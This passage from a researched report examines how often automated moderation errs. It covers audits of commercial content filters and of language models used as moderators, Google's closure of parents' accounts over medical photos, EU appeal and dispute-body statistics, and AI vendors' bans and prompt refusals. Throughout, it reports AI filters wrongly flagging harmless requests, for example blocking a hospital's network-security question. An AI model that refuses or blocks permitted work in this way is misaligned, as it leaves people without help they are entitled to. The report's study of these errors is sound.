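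| Service | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Google's parent company also owns the developer of Perspective, yet the two services make nearly opposite mistakes.

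The services did much worse on hateful statements that contain no slurs or threats. On a set of mostly machine-written examples, Amazon's service missed 52% and Perspective missed 75%. Errors varied by the group mentioned. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Services also tended to flag people who argued against hate speech or used a reclaimed slur about themselves.

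The services return a score, and the customer decides how high it must be before the website removes a comment. Hartmann and colleagues found signs that poorly chosen cut-offs caused some of these errors, and recommended that vendors give better guidance.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose language models working as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public tests. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Both are small models from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the best current ones. A newer model tested for reference, gpt-5.4-mini, flagged 10% and missed 19%. Some of the harmless items were written to look dangerous, so the false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary requests.

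Hu assumed that people would handle the items on which a model's confidence was lowest. The error rate on the remaining items fell for every model, but by much more for some than for others. All six main models were overconfident, so a company that reviews only low-confidence cases will miss many of its filter's mistakes.

Filters can also be less accurate in languages other than English. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on the same prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, scoring them out of 100 on how well they separated harmful from harmless prompts. Filters from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Lakera, a security company, all scored 5 to 10 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages. This fits Microsoft's warning that its filters may work less well in languages it didn't train them on.

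The people who labelled the prompts also disagreed among themselves. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not, although Thai law punishes insults, not criticism. Part of a filter's measured error rate therefore reflects the labellers' disagreement about the rule.

The audit closest to AI law is *Poly-Guard* (2025), which includes questions based on the EU's AI Act. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless questions, Meta's LlamaGuard 2 flagged 50%, and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety flagged 0.2%. Across 27 groups of questions, Amazon's rate ranged from zero to 94%. Microsoft's low rate doesn't prove its filter is better, because a filter that flags almost nothing also makes few false alarms.

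### Photographs taken for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's genital infection because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. According to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), Google closed his account two days later. He lost his email, family photographs and phone number, and couldn't receive security codes for many of his other accounts.

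Police searched everything Google held on him and concluded that "no crime occurred". Google refused to restore his account even after he sent it the police report. A father in Houston had almost the same experience that week. A law professor who writes about these crimes agreed with the police that medical images are not abuse material, because the parent takes them for a nonsexual reason. Software that examines the picture can't determine why it was taken, so in practice Google's category of abuse material was wider than the legal one.

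Google stood by both decisions. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the San Francisco photographs, and that it had found another video in the account it considered problematic. The father didn't remember the video but thought it showed an ordinary family morning in bed.

Scanning also does a lot of good. The US clearing house for such reports alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021, though that count included these two men's sons. Because missing a real victim is so harmful, a low threshold for reporting is easy to defend, but that doesn't justify keeping an account closed after the police have cleared its owner. A likelier explanation, based on the earlier model of when to block, is that one customer is worth very little to Google. The San Francisco father decided that suing wasn't worth the roughly $7,000 it would cost him.

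Google's error rate here is unknown. It disabled over 270,000 accounts for child sexual abuse material in 2021, so even a 1% error rate would mean more than 2,700 wrongly disabled accounts. Jasper (2022), writing for Google in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, said that such material is a very small part of what people upload. When software looks for something that rare, most of its alarms are false. Google's human reviewers should remove many of them, but they didn't in these two cases. According to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*, neither father recovered his account. A mother in Colorado recovered hers four months after losing it, after the newspaper contacted Google.

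### Europe's duties to explain and reconsider

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people formal ways to contest such decisions. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts someone's content or account must send them a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must include the facts the company relied on, whether it used automation, the law or contract term it applied, and how to seek redress. Online platforms, such as social networks, must also run an internal complaints system and send their statements of reasons to a public database.

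A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified dispute body outside the company. Its decisions don't bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith. These bodies can refuse disputes on whole subjects. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest, doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, so it couldn't have helped the two fathers.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions directly to the platforms over two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' decisions enforced their own terms and conditions rather than a law, so the platforms often misapplied rules they had written themselves.

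The public database is unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, analysed 630 million statements of reasons that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025, and compared them with the platforms' own summary reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database held only about 170,000. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly.

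The platforms' accuracy figures illustrate the base-rate problem. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but caught only 0.15% of violations. Facebook reported that its automated moderation was 100% accurate, caught 52% of violations, and was correct in 96% of its flags. If the 96% rate held for all 172 million actions that Facebook took on its own initiative under its terms in those six months, about 7 million were wrong.

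### What outside reviewers found

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre issued 10,285 decisions, but in 7,378 of them the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59%. Including the default rulings would raise that figure to 88%, but this would reflect how often platforms did not supply content more than how often their decisions were wrong.

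Users can also complain that a platform left harmful content up, so the centre's record covers both kinds of error:

| Subject | Removals the centre overturned | Decisions to leave content up that it overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 | 0 of 19 |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 | 36 of 45 |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 | 1,006 of 1,433 |

For restricted goods, all the mistakes the centre found were wrongful removals, as the theory predicts if platforms fear penalties for helping to sell drugs or weapons more than they fear annoying a user. For hate speech and fraud, it found mistakes in both directions. But campaign groups sent many of the hate speech cases and presumably chose posts that clearly broke the rules, so these figures probably overstate how often platforms make mistakes in their ordinary decisions.

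Another dispute body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 72% of the cases where it carried out a full legal review, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Some of them work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have reasons to emphasise the value of outside review.

### Why success rates differ so much

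App stores and AI companies also publish appeal figures. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 166,899 apps removed in 2025, about 72,000 of them in a cleanup of outdated apps. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers the company's bans of its own users.

| Who reviewed | What they reviewed | Appeals or cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online platforms | Their own moderation decisions in the EU, over two years | 165 million | 30% |
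| Appeals Centre Europe | Platforms' decisions, where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Apple | Its own app removals, 2025 | 26,305 | 1.6% |
| Apple | Its own closures of developer accounts, 2025 | 10,127 | 4.9% |
| Anthropic | Its own account bans, January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 10.6% |

These percentages don't show which companies are more accurate. Apple says its figures are low because most appeals come from developers it removed for fraud or illegality. Fraudulent developers have nothing to lose by appealing. But Apple also decides the appeals itself, and a company that never admitted a mistake would report an even lower rate.

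Selection bias is the main difficulty, because people decide whether to appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or 0.4%. If those reversals were correct, 42,000 is the minimum number of wrongful bans. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, 10.6% of all bans were wrong, or about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, since innocent people have the most reason to appeal, but some give up or never learn that they can.

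A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong. In the complaints from EU businesses covered by Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, Apple reversed 5 of 42 decisions, three of them after the developers had promised improvements. Apple also approved 387,087 app submissions in 2025 after first rejecting them, but it doesn't publish how many of those developers had changed their apps in between.

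### Has the right to appeal made enforcers more accurate?

Appeals have helped many people in the EU, where platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions. Outside rulings have had much less effect where platforms ignored them. Eder and colleagues report that content ended up as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

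There is little evidence that first decisions have improved. The share of challenges that succeeded fell from 35% in an earlier Commission tally, reported by PPC Land, to 30% in the later one. Platforms may have made fewer mistakes, or more people with weak cases may have appealed. At Apple, 1.6% of appeals against app removals succeeded in both 2024 and 2025, according to its own report and iClarified (2025).

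By contrast, Anthropic's reversal rate rose. In the second half of 2025 it reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or 3.3%, according to company figures quoted by the campaign No AI Lockout. Six months later the rate had tripled, and bans had risen almost eightfold from 1.45 million. These totals are consistent with Anthropic banning more innocent people as it expanded enforcement, or with it reviewing appeals more generously.

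Measuring whether drift has narrowed would require judging a random sample of decisions by the same standard each year. None of these companies or dispute bodies has published such a series. The Commission can at least fine platforms that obstruct complaints. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) reports preliminary findings on platforms' complaint procedures, with possible fines of up to 6% of global revenue. In the model's terms, such fines raise the cost of refusing to correct a mistake, but don't directly raise the cost of making one.

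### Do cloud AI filters have to explain themselves?

EU rules on appeals mostly do not cover cloud companies and AI vendors. A cloud company that stores customers' files is a hosting service, so it probably owes a statement of reasons when it closes an account in the EU for a breach of its terms. The duties to run a complaints system and accept outside dispute settlement apply to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public. Renting out an AI model does not normally involve spreading content to the public, and a filter that refuses a prompt does not remove anything the customer has published.

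Anthropic reads the law similarly for its chatbot. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some features of Claude.ai as covered, and explains that the classifiers that check prompts also work on features outside the Act. Its appeal form is for people whose accounts it has banned. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company said in June 2026, after a backlash, that it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. This commitment is voluntary, and the company can reverse it.

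Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation, but only to people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. A bank's customer could use it to ask about a refused loan, but a hospital probably could not use it to ask why a question about its own network security triggered a filter.

AWS, Google and Microsoft do not appear to publish how many requests their AI filters block or how many of those blocks are mistakes. Measuring wrongful blocks would not be difficult. If an independent reviewer judged 400 blocked requests chosen at random, the share of mistakes among them would be within about 5 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. The main obstacle is privacy, because the requests belong to customers and may contain patients' details or trade secrets. But customers hold copies of their own prompts, so a group of hospitals could ask a reviewer to judge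 a sample of their blocked requests without waiting for a cloud company.
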